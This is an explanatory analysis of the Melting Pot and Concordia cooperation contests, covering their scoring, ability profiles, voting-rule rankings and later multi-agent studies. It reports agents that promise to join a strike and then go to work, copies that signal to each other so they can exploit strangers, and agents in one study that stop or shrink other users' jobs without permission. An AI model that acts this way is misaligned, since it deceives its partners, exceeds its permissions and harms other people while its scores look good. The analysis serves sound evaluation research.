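The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that 15 submissions did better than its highest baseline, the rational agent, while Smith and colleagues find that only five did significantly better. Both counts can be correct. The rational agent came 16th in the first stage, and the foundation appears to have counted every entry above it. The lowest of these, Just_In_Time, was rated 1480 against the baseline's 1477, a difference that implies almost even odds on the Elo scale.

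In a stricter test, Smith and colleagues compared each agent's scores with the rational agent's, adjusted for the difficulty of each scenario, and checked whether the difference was larger than chance would explain. Five entries did significantly better than the rational agent. Most of the others were either statistically indistinguishable from it or significantly worse. Passing this test is better evidence that a scaffold helped than merely finishing above the baseline, because some entries would probably do that by luck even if all the scaffolds were equally good.

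### What the contestants reported

Twenty of the 25 final teams answered a survey after the contest. Fourteen said limited computing power restricted how much they could test their agents and try different models. The other six said they had enough.

The hardest problem for contestants was the behaviour of the language models. An agent would often say one thing in conversation and then do another. In the strike, an agent might promise to join and then go to work, and the others would lose a day's pay. The result alone would not show whether the agent had planned to free ride or the model had lost track of its promise. Smith and colleagues also report that models sometimes produced no meaningful output.

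The organisers changed the evaluation model partway through the contest, so teams could no longer use their earlier scores to judge whether a new version was better. All teams were ranked using the same model in the end, but the change may have hurt those that had tuned their agents to the earlier one. Contestants also complained about errors in the tutorial and a leaderboard that did not always update properly.

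Teams that had tried other core ideas first had an average rank of 10.4, against 22.0 for those that had not. Those who rated themselves highly at programming also tended to place well, while skill in game theory had little connection with rank and experience with language models was associated with worse results. These findings rest on at most 20 replies and self-reported skills, so they are weak evidence about what makes a good entrant. The programming result does fit the complaints about the software, since good programmers would have found it easier to work around the problems.

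## Whether the scores measured cooperation

Suppose two focal agents and one background agent each earn 10 in a game (the numbers are invented). If the focal agents remove the background agent and take over its resources, they earn 14 each and the background agent earns nothing. The focal return rises from 10 to 14, which improves the entry's place in the Melting Pot ranking, but the group's total reward falls from 30 to 28.

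Ranking entries on total reward would fix this case, but not every case like it. If the two focal agents earned 16 each after the removal, the total would rise to 32, so the removal would also raise a score based on the sum, even though the worst-off player's reward would still fall from 10 to 0. This supports the Melting Pot organisers' later view that they should have used several measures of welfare.

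Concordia's organisers tried to rule this out when they designed the tests. In their protocol, Smith and colleagues sort strategies into cooperative and uncooperative ones in advance, and score an agent by the share of players who end up cooperating with each other. The contest itself scored agents by their individual returns, because the organisers expected uncooperative play to usually lower them. The organisers also put uncooperative background agents into some of the held-out scenarios, to check that entries could adapt when there was nothing to gain from cooperating. A good score in those scenarios is more evidence of self-protection than of cooperation. In the survey after the contest, some entrants complained that the Elo ratings did not always match their intuitions about cooperation.

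### How entries recognised their own copies

Resident mode, where most agents are focal, rewards entries whose copies can recognise one another. The copies can then divide up roles among themselves and treat other agents differently without lowering their score.

In Territory, players claim walls by firing a beam. Marlshmallows, the winning Melting Pot team, also used this beam to help its agents recognise copies of themselves. Its agents began each game by turning and firing in a fixed sequence, and treated any neighbour that did not do the same as a background agent. An agent could typically see only four of the eight other players at the start, so the team also required two players to greet each other with the beam when they first came into view. A copy has at most eight players to greet, so the agents also classed anyone who fired the beam more than eight times as a background agent.

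In Clean Up, monkey_king's agents formed a line by the river within the first 30 steps. This let them find out how many copies were in the game, which their designers could not know in advance, and they divided the work accordingly. With two copies, one ate and the other cleaned when necessary. With four or more, one always cleaned, one cleaned when necessary, and the rest ate.

Trivedi and colleagues describe another Clean Up game, in which the background agent would clean if a focal agent started cleaning. The focal agents lined up to identify one another, got the background agent to start cleaning, and then switched to eating apples all the time.

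Two of the teams that trained their agents wanted to do something similar. In Allelopathic Harvest, rookie planned to mark its agents by turning them blue, an unpopular colour, so that they would not attack each other, but its mix-up of red and blue spoiled the plan. MeltingTeam thought the ideal strategy in the prisoner's dilemma was to cooperate with copies of its own agent and defect against everyone else. It could not find a way to tell the two apart using the image, so it trained its agents to cooperate with everyone.

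At least two Concordia entries also tried to detect copies of themselves. Sherlock used one strategy in games with other Sherlocks and another in games without them. Secret AIgent had a "clone-detection mechanism" meant to help identical agents cooperate. In the first stage, Sherlock ranked 23rd and Secret AIgent 20th out of 26 by Elo, both below the baseline. Copy detection did not give either entry a high rank, but it is unclear how often the detectors worked, and other parts of the two scaffolds may have been weak.

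### A loophole or a skill

The organisers defined cooperative intelligence as something an agent shows with many kinds of partner, but a private signal works with only one kind. The Marlshmallows agents would mistake a stranger who did not know to fire a beam at the wall for an enemy, even if it was willing to share the territory. The agents also did not have to work out a shared convention during the game, because one developer had written the same convention into every copy.

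However, identical agents do not coordinate automatically. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had groups of 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. When the researchers added a sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents that reason the same way from the same information tend to make the same choice, which is a problem when they need to choose differently.

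Something has to make the copies behave differently from one another. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tests this with groups of nine agents that share capacity for eight jobs. Groups running on a model called Sol completed 7.25 jobs on average when each agent had a different number in its prompt, 6.00 when the agents had no number, and 5.12 when they all had the same one. Results with Gemini were similar, but a third model, Haiku, made the same choice in every condition. In Clean Up, each copy's position in the line served the same purpose as the different numbers. Without a rule like this, all the copies might go to the river together or all stay in the orchard.

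Coordinating with copies is a real cooperative skill, and it is useful if many people run agents built on the same model. Two copies that divide up the cleaning help every player who eats apples, including the strangers. The loophole is that copies can also coordinate in ways that help only themselves, such as using a signal to choose whom to attack. Focal return can rise in both cases, so it is impossible to tell them apart from the score alone.

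### How an ability profile works

A single average also doesn't show which skills an agent has, so the organisers of both contests estimated ability profiles using a statistical method called measurement layouts. An exam board can similarly estimate a pupil's algebra and geometry separately from a mixed paper, provided someone has labelled which skills each question needs.

The first step is to label each test with what it demands. The second is to compare the agent's ability *a* with the demand *d*, usually through a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a probability:

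P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

If ability equals demand, the probability is 0.5. If ability is one unit higher, it is about 0.73. When a test demands several skills, the method multiplies the probabilities, so being good at one skill does not fully make up for being bad at another. For example, if ability equals one demand and is one unit above another, the result is 0.5 × 0.73, or about 0.37.

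In the third step, a program searches for the abilities that best explain the agent's scores and gives a range of plausible values for each. Researchers can then check this profile by using it to predict scores the program was not given.

Trivedi and colleagues profiled eight Melting Pot entries in this way. The top entry was weak in the prisoner's dilemma but strong in visiting, defence and flexibility. An otherwise weak entry was the best of the eight at Allelopathic Harvest. The profiles predicted scores with an average squared error of 0.025, compared with 0.042 for guessing each entry's average score. However, four of the eight "abilities" were just the four games, and we can't tell from an agent's skill at Territory whether it cooperates.

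### The reanalysis of Melting Pot

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reexamined the same contest in *Beyond the high score*, focusing on social skills. All five researchers had also worked on the contest report.

The researchers used the results of 26 entries on the 51 held-out scenarios. Most entries had played each scenario 80 times, and eight weaker ones had played each 20 times. The researchers averaged the scores over blocks of five episodes, which gave 816 data points for each of most entries and 204 for each of the weaker ones. They used 80% of each entry's data points to estimate its profile and the other 20% to test the predictions.

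The organisers had given the scenarios 16 yes-or-no labels. Three labels (partner choice, time pressure and ostracism) applied to exactly the same scenarios, and teaching and sanctioning also matched each other, so the researchers kept one label from each set. They then dropped every label that was not associated with lower scores, reasoning that demanding an ability should make a test harder. Seven remained: prosocial newcomers, visitor, time pressure, convention following, teaching, forgiveness and reciprocity.

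Because the labels were yes or no, the researchers replaced the logistic comparison with a simpler rule. Each entry has seven abilities between 0 and 1, plus a "base chance" that stands in for any skill the scenario does not demand. The predicted score is the product of seven numbers, one for each label:

predicted score = λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ₇

Here λ is the entry's ability if the scenario has that label, and its base chance if not. Small differences in base chance change the predicted score a lot. In a scenario with none of the seven labels, an entry with a base chance of 0.85 has a predicted score of 0.85⁷, or about 0.32, while an entry with a base chance of 0.77 has a predicted score of about 0.16. The published estimates for a leading entry and a weaker one are about this far apart.

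For most entries, the profiles predicted scores better than the entry's own average did. They were about as accurate as linear regression and slightly less accurate than two more flexible machine-learning models, neither of which estimates abilities. For several entries all the methods predicted poorly, so Tešić and colleagues interpreted only profiles that explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores. They split the data into training and test sets by data point, not by scenario, so the test data almost certainly came from scenarios that were also in the training data. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence that the profiles would predict results in new scenarios.

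Higher-scoring entries had clearly higher base chances, meaning they did relatively well where the labelled social skills were not needed, but their social abilities were not consistently higher. The entries hardly differed in teaching, forgiveness or time pressure, and some low scorers did better than high scorers on reciprocity, convention following and prosocial newcomers. All three entries from the top team had reciprocity estimates near 0.4, while two from another team had estimates above 0.8. Several trained entries also had high base chances, so the pattern was not limited to hand-written rules.

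Tešić and colleagues conclude that the leading entries plausibly gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward social skill. The low background returns are consistent with this, but the profiles alone don't establish it, for two reasons that the researchers acknowledge. A scenario with none of the seven labels may still require a kind of cooperation that they dropped from the analysis because it was associated with higher scores. The model also doesn't account for which game an entry was playing, so an entry that excelled at one game could appear to have a high base chance.

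The top team's entries had an estimated visitor ability of about 0.98, the best result, while most others were between 0.5 and 0.75. Visitor ability was one of the seven supposedly social skills, so the team's success was not limited to situations where those skills were unnecessary. But a visitor can succeed by freeloading as well as by fitting in, and the estimate does not show which the agents did.

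### Persuasion in Concordia

Smith and colleagues applied the same method to Concordia, adding labels for the five settings and for resident or visitor mode. They found that persuasion was the main ability separating the best agents from the contest's baseline, the rational agent. The lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. This result looks more encouraging than the one from Melting Pot because the top agents stood out on a social skill.

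The finding depends heavily on what the persuasion label measures. Only haggling lacks the label, so an agent that generally did well in the other four settings would look persuasive. The label also describes what a scenario requires, not how the agent acted in it. An agent could persuade a fellow worker to join a strike that benefits them both, or to strike while the agent goes to work.

Separately from the scoring, the organisers had a language model read the game logs and rate agents from 1 to 5 on ten traits, including fairness, empathy and consistency. Agents with better ratings tended to earn higher returns. This correlation is the most direct evidence from either contest that high scorers behaved cooperatively, although a language model may rate polite wording too highly.

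### How far the Concordia ranking can be trusted

Smith and colleagues recalculated the ranking under three voting rules, treating the test results as ballots. Copeland's method counts how many rivals each agent beats head to head. Ranked Pairs starts with the most decisive head-to-head results and ignores any later result that contradicts them. Iterative Maximal Lotteries finds an agent, or a random mixture of agents, that no rival beats on average. It ranks that agent or mixture first, removes it and repeats.

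| Agent | Elo, first stage | Copeland | Ranked Pairs | Maximal Lotteries | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 2= | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| in2ai_megamind | 1 | 1 | 1= | 1 | 6 by Elo, 4 by the others |
| super_agent | 3 | 6 | 1= | 2 | 4 by Elo, 5 by the others |
| rational agent (baseline) | 16 | 14= | 14 | 15= | 5 by Elo, 6 by the others |

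The choice of rule had its greatest effect on which agents reached the final. If the organisers had picked their five finalists by Ranked Pairs, the eventual winner, taehun_cgcal, would have placed eighth and missed the final. It came 13th under an experimental rule that treats every run as a separate election. The agent xaurish_v2v_agent, which missed the final because it was seventh by Elo, would have qualified under both Copeland and Maximal Lotteries. Smith and colleagues write that taehun_cgcal was never in the first stage's top five, but their own tables place it there under three of the rules.

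In the final, all four scoring rules give the same top three in the same order, so the winner did not depend on the scoring formula. Because all the rules used the same games, their agreement doesn't show that the same agents would win again. The rules disagree about in2ai_megamind, which came last by Elo but fourth under the voting rules, ahead of the baseline. Its fall below the baseline may therefore be partly due to how Elo works.

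Several contestants also reported much higher scores in development than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues think the entries may have been tuned too closely to the practice scenarios, in which case the low scores would be weaker evidence of how well language models can cooperate. The change of evaluation model partway through may also have contributed to the drop. There were only 14 held-out scenarios across five settings, so one odd scenario could noticeably affect an agent's result. All the results came from one model, Gemma 2.

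### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the contest's scenarios on newer models, but experiments with other games suggest that the choice of model matters. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) compares two sizes of the same open model in a bargaining game where players lose out if they claim the same items. The version with about 120 billion parameters did much better than the 20-billion version on its own payoff, the players' joint welfare and coordination. Having the models reason for longer did not help. Low scores with a 9-billion-parameter model may therefore partly reflect its size.

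More capable models still have trouble when each agent serves a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five recent models in 77 scenarios involving shared budgets, calendars, bookings and software releases. It compared giving each user a separate agent with having one coordinator act for everyone. In one setting, researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, separate agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, while the coordinator achieved 64%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen.

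The same experiment shows that a good group score can also hide bad behaviour. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per game. Games with such interference usually had higher total value than games of the same scenario without it. Adding background return to the Melting Pot score would have exposed agents that harmed strangers, but even a measure covering every player's reward can fail to show whether the players agreed to what happened.

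Some failures were easy to fix. When patients' agents competed for appointments at a full clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and act on information from other callers raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Something similar may be true of Concordia's scaffolds, but Paliskara and colleagues did not use the contest's scenarios or test its entries. Their results show that cooperation problems persist in much stronger models, but not whether persuasion would still separate the best agents or whether taehun_cgcal would still win. Smith and colleagues have released the scenarios and the entrants' code, so other researchers could test both questions by running the 2024 entries on a current model.
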